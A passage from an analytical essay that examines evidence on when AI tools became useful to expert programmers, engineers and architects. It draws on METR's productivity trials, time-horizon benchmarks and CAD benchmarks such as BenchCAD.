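after adjusting for how hard the tasks were. A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24 percent, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted −39 and −38 percent. The result was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39, so the developers were slower with AI. When the study was over, they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

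The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest but wrong about whether AI helped, which is a serious problem for expert testimony. dynomight's estimate of a 50 percent gain at mathematics is the same kind of evidence.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when they shouldn't have. They knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complex, the output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody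 had written down. The evidence for each explanation is tentative because the study had only 16 developers.

A simple calculation shows how the same kind of tool can help with a toy server and slow down an expert. Suppose a piece of code takes *w* minutes to write by hand, and asking AI for it and checking the result takes *c* minutes. If the result is usable with probability *p*, and the programmer otherwise writes the code by hand, the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*. This is less than *w* only if

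*c* < *p* × *w*

With *p* at 0.44, asking and checking must take less than 44 percent of the time it would take to write the code, or the tool saves no time. In the Copilot trial, writing time (*w*) was long for anyone who had to look up how HTTP works, and the time to ask and check (*c*) was short because the twelve tests did most of the checking. *p* was probably high too, since the models had been trained on many similar servers. A developer with five years on a project can write a change quickly but has to check an AI's version carefully, because it may pass every test and still break an unwritten convention.

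### What agents changed

A coding agent raises *p* by finding the relevant files in a project itself and fixing some of its own mistakes before anyone looks at the result. It also lowers *c*, because the programmer can do something else while it works.

Agents also needed more reliable models before they could help experts. Cursor already had an agent in early 2025, and the developers in METR's trial used its agent or chatbot on most of the tasks that allowed AI. Becker and colleagues report early tests in which agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help, often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. A layperson would probably have been satisfied with code that ran, but the projects' maintainers would have sent it back.

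Anthropic released its agent Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Agents let non-programmers describe an app and get a working one without reading the code, a practice known as "vibe coding". Professionals saw the improvement later. One developer's account, *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), dates it to December 2025 and argues that METR's trial had measured "a specific tool set at a specific moment".

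METR had already started another trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported data in February on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, making them about 1.2 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, making them 1.04 times as fast, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no change, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

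METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

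The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly, but not that it made them faster, since the developers in the first trial had mistakenly believed that too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could have affected the results. Its adjustment raises the overall speed-up in METR's data from 6 percent to about 20 percent, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains.

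A newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal. It suggests that better models still bring large gains, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

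### The time horizon

METR also tests models working alone. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

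P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the positive number *b* determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. Setting the probability to 80 percent gives a shorter horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/*b*), which is a quarter of *h* if *b* is 1.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one five-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

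The human times come from people who are new to the code, like newly hired contractors. This helps explain the slowdown in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about one hour, but the tasks in the trial took people who knew the code two hours on average and would have taken newcomers longer.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
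| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first four values are from METR's revised estimates of January 2026, and the last is from a reference page, *METR Benchmarking*. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019. The revised estimates give 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher made forecasts in January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

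The trend is more certain than the individual values, especially the recent ones. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated how long the others would take. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of analysis also affects the results more as the best models fail fewer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

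*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a range of about 5 to 28 hours. The choice of tasks affects the horizons even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a similar doubling time of about five months, but horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Opus 4.6.

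Equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the bottom of this easier range, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 is less impressive than it looks.

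METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

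In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the time horizon greatly exaggerates what models can do in real work. He compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. From benchmark scores, he estimates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure he derives from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes.

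The gap is too large to dismiss, but the 80 percent threshold probably exaggerates it. Some real requests are vague or impossible, and if nobody could have carried out a fifth of them, even a perfect model could not get above 80 percent at any task length. Naam also had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units, which adds error. Still, professionals have to deal with vague requests too, and METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean a programmer can hand over a week's work and expect to get it back finished.

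### Adoption in 2026

Programmers have been paying for agents. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by early February 2026, nine months after its release, Claude Code had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. That is one month's revenue, just over $200 million, multiplied by twelve. The figure doesn't show how many of the customers were experts.

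In the same month, METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub at about 4 percent. That is a lot for a single product less than a year old, and it excludes rival agents and any AI-written code that people committed under their own names. But it is far from showing that most programmers had changed how they work.

The reported gains are largest inside the AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, think the staff probably overestimate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 times for engineers at the leading companies, and he treats the 1.04 times from METR's trial as roughly a lower bound. The size of the speedup is therefore very uncertain,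 but the rise is more informative. If staff had exaggerated by a constant factor, the true speedup would still have more than tripled, and it is hard to see why they would have come to exaggerate so much more within seven months.

### Expertise, review and lost skill

Professionals disagree about who gains from these tools. Goedecke, in *LLMs reward expertise*, argues that knowledge of the field is the most important skill in prompting. Anyone can now get passable code by asking for it, but a programmer who understands a codebase can tell the model that a solution should be simpler, or that the project already has a function for that. Goedecke, who works at GitHub, can do this with the systems he owns, but could not have steered ChatGPT through the mathematics that Terence Tao discussed with it. Birchtree's *Not all "vibe coding" is created equal* similarly argues that agents let less technical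 people create code, but that working with agents is a very different experience for someone who understands the code.

The trials seem to contradict this. In 2022 the less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot, and in 2025 AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. But a trial measures the gain compared with what the same person, or a similar one, can do without AI. An expert may get better work out of a model than a novice and still save less time, because the expert was already fast. As models become able to handle larger tasks, knowing what to ask for becomes more important relative to working quickly by hand. Goedecke was writing in 2026 about much stronger models than those in either trial, so both findings may be right for their time.

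The most common complaint is about review, because the person who has to read an agent's code is often not the person who asked for it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that in one test, open-source maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. A contributor who submits such a change may have saved an afternoon but used up an hour of the maintainer's time. Revenue and commit counts don't measure that time, and METR's trials included the time developers spent responding to reviewers but not the reviewers' own time.

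Review also depends on skill, and many programmers worry about losing theirs. If Goedecke is right, the tools are most valuable to people who know their codebase well, and people mostly gained that knowledge by writing the code. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison shows how quickly a habit can form, much like the reliance on ChatGPT that Gallagher calls doping in mathematics, but it isn't evidence that the developer had become worse at programming. None of the trials followed people for long enough to test whether AI use erodes skill. The question matters most for beginners, who may never have to build up the knowledge that experienced programmers now draw on.

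Even the best models still need someone to check their work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### The lag

AI became useful to different programmers at different times. Freelancers saved time with it on a small program in June 2022, while developers with years of experience on a large project were still slower with it in the first half of 2025. December 2025 is a reasonable date for when AI began to help these experienced developers, since METR thinks tools from late 2025 probably sped them up, and the date fits the only developer's account that names a month. The statistical evidence for that date is weak.

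February 2026 is about the earliest date at which one could defend the claim that AI had transformed programming. By then Claude Code had large revenue, and METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI.

| Clock starts | Useful for small programs (June 2022) | Useful on large, familiar projects (December 2025) | Transformative, if from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | experts first, by 5 months | 3.1 years | 3.2 years |
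| GPT-4, March 2023 | experts first, by 9 months | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| Claude Code, May 2025 | experts first, by 35 months | 7 months | 9 months |

GPT-4 is the usual starting point, but ChatGPT is at least as good a choice because it was the first tool that large numbers of non-programmers used to get code by asking for it. If *L* is three years, the strong form of the rule just holds when counting from GPT-4 but just fails when counting from ChatGPT. If *L* is four years, it holds from either starting point.

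Both results assume that AI had transformed programming by February 2026, which is doubtful. The evidence comes mainly from open-source developers and the staff of AI companies, and most programmers are neither. One could reasonably say there is still no proof that most programmers now work differently. In that case, the lag from GPT-4 would be 3.7 years so far.

If saving time on a toy server in the Copilot trial counts as being useful to experts, they benefited before the public was impressed, and programming doesn't test the rule. The server wasn't a real task and many of the freelancers weren't experts, but professionals do write plenty of small, routine code, and Copilot probably helped some of them with it in 2022. The case for "amateurs first" therefore depends on the harder parts of the job, where experts knew a large project so well that early AI tools were more trouble than they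 were worth.

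## Computer-aided design: machine parts and building drawings

Coding agents can also design physical objects, because a program can describe a shape as easily as a web page, but mistakes cost more. *BenchCAD* (2026), a web post about the benchmark of that name, notes that a wrong CAD program produces a wrong physical part, which someone machines and then throws away. Amateurs often can't see such a mistake in a picture, so they may judge the output very differently from experts.

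### What a CAD model contains

A mesh represents the surface of an object as small flat triangles, which is enough for a video game or a simple 3D print. A CAD model stores exact dimensions and usually also the steps that build the solid, such as drawing a rectangle, pulling it up into a block and cutting a hole. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, explains that these recorded steps let a designer change the diameter of an existing hole. A mesh stores no diameter to edit, because the hole in it is just a ring of short straight edges.

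The first AI tools for 3D design mostly turned a picture or a description into a mesh. In *Does Text-to-CAD Model Generation Really Work?*, Magarotto and White (2025) say that many such tools export STL files, a common mesh format for 3D printing, which are "not fun to edit". Stevenson thinks that their dimensions inevitably come out wrong and that nobody can make mechanical parts this way. On a screen, however, a mesh of a bracket can look identical to a CAD model of it.

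Parts also have to fit together. No machine cuts metal to an exact size, so engineers give each important dimension a tolerance, the range within which they will accept the finished part. For a 20 mm shaft that has to turn inside a 20 mm hole, an engineer might accept any shaft between 19.980 and 19.993 mm and any hole between 20.000 and 20.021 mm. The gap is then between 0.007 and 0.041 mm, so the shaft turns freely without rattling. If an AI model draws both at 20 mm and gives no tolerances, the drawing looks perfect, but some of the shafts made from it will jam.

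A layperson can see whether a gear has teeth, but an engineer also wants to know whether the teeth will mesh with another gear's and whether the design will still work after it is resized. The benchmark paper *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says of parts that only look right: "The geometry passes the eye but fails the caliper."

### How a language model makes a part

Most text-to-CAD tools ask a language model to write a program that builds the part. The program may be in OpenSCAD, a language for describing solids, or use CadQuery, an add-on to the programming language Python. For a flat bracket with four bolt holes, the CadQuery program can be very short:

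```
length, width, thickness = 80, 50, 6
hole, edge = 6.6, 10

bracket = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .rect(length - 2*edge, width - 2*edge, forConstruction=True)
    .vertices()
    .hole(hole))
```

The first two lines set the dimensions in millimetres, including the diameter of the holes and the distance from their centres to the edges. The rest makes a block, selects its top face, marks out a 60 by 30 mm rectangle and drills a hole at each corner of the rectangle. Someone who wants thicker bolts can change the hole diameter from 6.6 to 9 and run the program again.

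An agent can run and debug this program like any other. It can also render pictures of the part from several sides, look for missing or misplaced features, and take measurements. The bracket's volume in cubic millimetres should be

80 × 50 × 6 − 4 × π × 3.3² × 6 ≈ 23,179

A volume of about 23,384 would mean that one hole is missing. The agent can then correct the code and repeat the checks.

None of these checks can show that 60 mm was the right distance between the holes. If the user asked only for "a bracket with four holes", the model made up all five dimensions. Someone trying the tool out of curiosity may be delighted with the result, but an engineer needs a bracket that fits a particular machine.

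Stevenson partly credits the recent progress to this cycle of inspecting and revising. He writes that Claude Fable 5.2 could detect a failing layout, discard it and try again, whereas many text-to-3D systems just generate a shape.

### Hands-on tests

Researchers tested GPT-4 on design and manufacturing tasks within months of its release. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?* (2023) describes experiments in turning a written request into a design, turning the design into manufacturing instructions and calculating how well the design would perform. It reports both benefits and limitations at each stage.

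Xometry Pro's *We Tested 7 Text-to-CAD Tools* (2025), from a company that runs a marketplace for manufactured parts, assessed whether commercial tools were useful to engineers. One of the seven, Zoo, made accurate, editable models of simple parts, such as a cylinder 20 mm long with specified diameters. Xometry Pro also liked its sliders for adjusting the dimensions afterwards. But an engineer can draw a cylinder in moments, so even a perfect result saves almost no time.

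Ralph Grabowski, a journalist with an engineering degree who has written about CAD since 1985, tried several newer products in May 2026. In *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, published in August by the trade magazine Machine Design, he reports asking a tool called AdamCAD for a lock washer, a split metal ring that stops a bolt from working loose. The part looks simple, but he had found that AI systems had trouble with it.

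AdamCAD has a language model write an OpenSCAD program, and the user chooses among four models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the washer right in about 40 seconds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were quicker but produced inaccurate parts, and Grabowski gave up on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 after an hour. The four attempts used 176 of his 200 free daily credits. He still considered AdamCAD one of the better generators, and thought it worth a look for anyone who finds it more convenient than their parts library, where the washer is already correct.

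Grabowski also tried the AI assistant in Onshape, a CAD program that runs in a web browser. He selected a part and asked how thick it should be. The assistant gave a wordy answer that recommended a thickness analysis tool and linked to a general video about new features. When he asked where the tool was, he got another paragraph and a link to the help file. He could not try two more ambitious products, LeoAI and Bananaz, because neither company responded to his requests. Grabowski's *Newcomers Who Bet $9 Billion on AI for MCAD, Part 2* describes a common kind of AI in established CAD systems as a chatbot that saves users from hunting for commands.

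ayesha (2026), in *We Tried Text-to-CAD Tools So You Don't Have To*, gives more detail about failures. The post reads like marketing for custom software and doesn't say which tool failed at what, so it is weak evidence, but its findings are plausible. A mounting plate with four holes and a central cutout was good enough to export at the first attempt, and one more prompt turned its main dimensions into variables. Fillets, which are rounded edges, caused more trouble, because the code could select the wrong edges and either crash or produce a valid part that nobody wanted. With assemblies, a tool might understand each part but lose track of how the parts connected.

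Amateurs had better luck with their own projects. In July 2026 David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, posted a picture of a rack that Claude Fable had designed for three laptop mainboards. He had 3D-printed and assembled it by following the model's instructions. A PC Gamer writer who had been wary of AI covered the rack in an article titled *AI did a surprisingly good job with designing a rack*. Later that month Scheffers (2026), in *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?*, described a digital clock built by Lee Hutchinson, who isn't a mechanical engineer. Language models had designed its case "somewhat-successfully".

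Small errors matter little in printed racks and clock cases. If a slot is half a millimetre too tight, the owner can file it or print another. The owner can also see whether the mainboard fits, whereas an amateur can't check a proof of the Collatz conjecture. So some amateurs have good reason to be impressed by AI CAD tools, but a rack that holds three mainboards on a shelf is little evidence that the same tool could design one for a vehicle, where vibration might crack the part.

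The most impressive demonstration so far involves electronics. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, Anthropic had begun testing its models on basic circuits with Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards. Those models couldn't reliably lay out a board and struggled to design components that fitted together. According to Stevenson, the new designs included 3D-printable cases, and Claude kept track of the clearance between case and board.

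Anthropic was testing its own product, and three working prototypes are too few to show how often such a design would fail. But making parts fit was one of the main things earlier tools could not do, and a device that works when assembled is harder to fake than a good picture.

### Benchmarks, and what their scores miss

Zhang and colleagues released the first version of BenchCAD in May 2026. It contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, including gears, springs and drill bits. About half of the families take their dimensions from published engineering standards. In the main task, a model receives four views of a part and writes a program to rebuild it.

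The benchmark scores the result mainly by intersection over union (IoU). The scoring program divides space into small cubes and calculates

IoU = (volume inside both parts) / (volume inside at least one of them)

A perfect copy scores 1, but a part with a high score may still be unusable. Suppose the model puts two of the four holes in the bracket 2 mm too close to the edge, so that they are 62 mm from the other pair instead of 60. The bracket will not fit over 6 mm bolts already fixed in a machine, but its IoU is 0.987. A plate with no holes would score 0.966.

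Zhang and colleagues warn that a single shape score can overestimate a model's ability, and they add measures of fine features and of whether the program uses the right operations. They also test editing, where a model has to change an existing part as instructed. The editing score measures how much of the gap between the original part and the target the model has closed:

(IoU of result and target − IoU of original and target) / (1 − IoU of original and target)

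Negative scores count as zero. If the task is to add the four holes to a plain plate, doing nothing scores 0, and adding all four but misplacing two scores about 0.61. This is more sensible than 0.987, but a bracket that doesn't fit still gets more than half marks.

In May the best general-purpose model got a combined score of only 0.318 for rebuilding parts from pictures. The best editing score was 0.865, but editing relied on written instructions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the instructions with a picture of the finished part, every model's score fell to nearly zero, because a plain picture contains no measurements.

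Some of the failures would be easy for a layperson to miss. One model drew a bolt with the right overall body but no thread. Another part was a coil spring made to a German standard, which requires the coils to tighten near the ends so that the spring has a flat base, but the model spaced them evenly. The error in a twisted bracket was more obvious, because it came out as two brackets at right angles with no twisted section between them.

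Stevenson reported in September that scores on this first version had risen from the low 20s to 95.9 percent in about eight months, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the lead. He also pointed out that rebuilding an existing part from pictures is not the same as designing a new one.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models do worse on kinds of parts they haven't trained on. They trained a small model on BenchCAD but left out ten families of parts. It scored 0.75 on the families it had trained on and 0.46 on the other ten. A model trained on all the families scored 0.82 on those ten, so they weren't especially hard. The parts and programs are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training, although there is no direct evidence that they did. A large model may well generalise better than a small one, but a score of 96 percent on familiar kinds of parts probably overstates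 how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

Version 2.1, the one with 100 cases, is much harder and includes whole assemblies. BenchCAD's project page had announced in July that the second version would test agents that use tools and improve their work over several rounds. Claude Fable 5.1 did well on the old version and badly on the new one, as figures from Stevenson and from AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)*, a page that collects benchmark results, show:

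| BenchCAD version | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Fable 5.1 | with tools | 0.843 |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 0.444 |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 0.835 |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 0.754 |

Scores from different versions or set-ups aren't directly comparable, so only the second and third rows can be compared directly, and the last two can't be used to measure how much Fable 5.2 gained from working in Claude Code. What Fable 5.2's higher score means for an engineer depends on how the remaining errors are spread across the designs. A score of 0.835 could mean that about five designs in six are right, or that nearly all are slightly wrong.

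CADGenBench comes closer to testing whether parts fit. Hugging Face's *CADGenBench (Inputs)* describes its 81 tasks, all based on real mechanical parts. In 49, an AI system must build a part from an engineering drawing. In the other 32, it must make a described change to an existing part. The answer must be a STEP file, a format that stores exact surfaces and opens in most CAD programs.

A file that doesn't describe a valid solid fails. Other files receive a weighted average of three scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches, how well the bolt holes, slots and other joining features match, and whether the solid has the right structure of faces and openings. The misplaced holes in the bracket would therefore lower its score directly, even though they take up little of the plate's volume. Hugging Face keeps the correct answers private, which makes it harder for models to learn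 them in training. When CADGenBench came out in June 2026, it judged AI models too imprecise for functional parts. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have been released since then, so that judgment may already be out of date.

Other benchmarks measure whether a design works or whether an engineer could change it later. The 17 tasks in *CAD-bench* range from basic solids to pairs of threaded parts and working gear trains. A related paper on the same benchmark, also titled *CAD-bench*, warns that a design can run, render and resemble the request but still fail mechanically. *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks* describes Parametric CAD Bench, which combines its scores with a harmonic mean so that a good shape can't make up for a model that is hard to edit. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.2 average 0.58, but their harmonic mean is 0.33. GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored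 0.832.

### An architect tests 13 models

Architects need drawings more than solid parts. A construction set contains the scaled plans, side views and details that a building department needs to grant a permit and a builder needs to do the work. AI image generators had been producing attractive pictures of buildings for years, but Stephen Gallagher (2026) writes in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* that they were relevant only to artistic rendering, a small part of an architect's work. He found that as late as spring 2026, the best models could produce only crude, cartoonish technical drawings.

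Gallagher, an architect who has worked in the building industry since the 2000s, asked 13 models to draft a full set of construction drawings for a simple house. He gave each model his rough sketches of the house and a full set he had drafted some years earlier for a different house. An experienced drafter could have produced the new set from these materials. The models drew the sheets directly, without using existing CAD software.

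Claude Opus 3, from 2024, refused to draw anything. Models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly produced simple cartoons. No model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was the only one to draw the roof correctly, which was difficult because the roof had two different slopes. After corrections, Gallagher judged its set of drawings good enough to obtain a building permit.

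Gallagher didn't give every model the same help. The worst got no feedback, while Opus 5.5 got written comments and two rounds of redlines, the corrections a senior architect marks on a junior colleague's drawings. He defends this as closer to how architects work. The unequal feedback makes the finished sets hard to compare, but the ranking doesn't depend on it, because Opus 5.5 had already produced the best first draft. That draft got the overall shape of the roof right but had mistakes along the roof's edges, which the model fixed after Gallagher marked them.

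Many of the flaws reminded Gallagher of a talented but inexperienced person's work, and he found correcting them "surprisingly routine". This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because he can recognise a bad drawing and was using the model much as he would use an employee. But he tested only one simple house, and he himself decided that the set of drawings was good enough for a permit. A timed comparison would also have to include his redlining, since METR's trial found that programmers could be badly wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

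When a client asks for a change, an architect using a program such as Revit can alter one dimension of a three-dimensional model, and the connected parts adjust automatically. Separate AI drawings aren't linked by such a model. An agent could redraw the sheets affected by moving a wall, but someone would have to check that they still agreed with one another.

Gallagher says his profession seems "mostly unaware" of these abilities. He thinks this is because the change was sudden and getting good results takes careful prompting. He expects architects to move from producing the work to supervising models that produce it, as programmers did in the past year.

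The architect's account doesn't fit the idea that laypeople are impressed first. He found out how well AI could draft by trying each new model on his own work. There is little sign that many laypeople had noticed AI's construction drawings, or could have told a good one from a bad one. Experts may have noticed AI's drafting first, but laypeople were impressed years earlier if pictures of buildings count as AI's first impressive work in architecture.

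### Describing a shape in words

A common objection to text-to-CAD is that describing a shape takes longer than drawing it. The bracket needs only one sentence and five numbers, but the handle of a power drill has surfaces that curve in several directions and blend into one another, and most people would struggle to describe it. ayesha found that with blended surfaces and fillets that depend on each other, the prompt quickly became a long specification, possibly harder to write than modeling the part by hand.

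This objection comes mostly from people who can already use CAD. In *Mark Burhop on AI For Engineers*, Roopinder Tara interviews a former Siemens leader who thinks the biggest obstacle in product design is the interface, not geometry. The introduction compares CAD to a cockpit full of controls that the user has to relearn every time. Someone who rarely opens the program may be glad to type a paragraph instead.

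By the inequality from the section on programming, an AI tool saves time only if asking and checking take less than *p* × *w*, where *p* is the chance of a usable result and *w* is the time needed without AI. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for the bracket. An engineer who can model it in three minutes has 2.7 minutes to ask and check. An amateur who would first need ten hours of lessons has about nine hours. The same tool, with the same error rate, can therefore save the amateur hours while slowing the engineer down.

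The objection applies less to newer agents, because they can also work from drawings. An engineer can sketch the part on paper, add the important dimensions and leave the modelling to the agent. Gallagher gave Opus 5.5 sketches at the start and marked-up sheets later, so he seldom had to describe a roof in words. Most of the tasks in CADGenBench and some in BenchCAD 2.1 also start from engineering drawings.

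Models did very badly in the early BenchCAD results when they had only a picture, but those pictures lacked the dimensions that an engineering drawing includes. The results may therefore be weaker evidence against this answer than they seem. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding pictures of the original part to the written instructions barely helped, but they tested models from early 2026.

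Someone still has to choose a part's dimensions before an agent can work from its engineering drawing. By the time the drawing is complete, most of the design decisions have been made, so the agent saves only the work of building the model. That may be most of a drafter's job. For a senior engineer who spends a fifth of the week on modelling, eliminating that work would raise productivity by 25 percent, by the same formula that explained the modest gains in mathematics.

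### What is still missing

AI tools have produced a few good prototypes and one permit-quality house, but they are still far from changing how most engineers and architects work. Tolerances are probably the largest technical gap for machine parts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't check the full set of manufacturing tolerances or material specifications that the standards require, and leaves out assembly information and the unwritten intentions behind a design. A score of 100 percent on the first BenchCAD therefore wouldn't show whether a model can specify how a shaft should fit its hole.

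This work leaves little room for error. upFront.eZine's *SaaS CAD Suffers With Other Victims of AI* states that "close enough is not good enough," since a milling machine will drill a hole wherever its instructions place it. A programmer can often find a fault by rerunning the software at almost no cost, but an engineer may not find one until the metal part arrives, so the engineer's checking has to happen earlier and takes longer.

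Besides the shape itself, companies also need part numbers, revisions, material properties, bills of materials and an approval history, according to ayesha. An agent connected to a company's records could probably fill in most of these, but a tool that produces a single STEP file supplies none of them. Established vendors have an advantage because their software already manages many of those records. In *The next stage in 3D design is here*, Haley describes a plan by Autodesk, one of the largest CAD companies, to combine AI that generates 3D shapes with ordinary editable CAD. Because this is a vendor's promise, it is better evidence of what customers demand than of what the tools can do.

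Expert opinion has started to shift. In May 2026 Grabowski predicted that once the hype settled, AI would become a "side-extra" in CAD, as virtual reality had. By November, in *CAD Heading into Stormy Waters*, Grabowski (2026) called it the biggest game-changer mechanical CAD had seen in years. He was writing partly about the software business, where he thinks AI could let small competitors build their own CAD programs, so he may not have changed his mind about engineers' daily work. Still, his tone changed notably in six months, even though he had seen many fashions in CAD come and go.

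Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of the new agents with working engineers or architects. Such a trial could measure the time until another engineer approved the design for manufacture. It would be slower and more expensive than METR's trials of programmers, particularly if the researchers made and tested the parts.

CAD is therefore an unfinished case. The date of July 2026 for the first lay impression of AI-designed parts is tentative and rests on little more than coverage of a rack and a clock case. Gallagher's test suggests that AI became useful for simple building drawings in late September, and Anthropic's prototypes suggest something similar for electronics by November. Neither result is strong enough to establish a lag of two to four months, especially since Zoo could already make accurate simple parts in August 2025, before the apparent lay impression. There is no good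 evidence yet that AI has transformed experts' work in any of these areas. With *L* at five years from July 2026, the strong form of the rule has until July 2031 to come true.

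## Machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers study how to build and train AI models, so tools that help them also help to produce better tools. Forecasters watch the field closely for this reason. Its results are harder to check than a finished bracket, which an engineer can measure to find out whether it fits. An experiment can run without errors and produce correct numbers, but researchers may still learn nothing worth knowing from it.

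Machine-learning research has five main parts: choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, writing and running the code, interpreting the results, and writing them up. Epoch AI divides the work of researchers at a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

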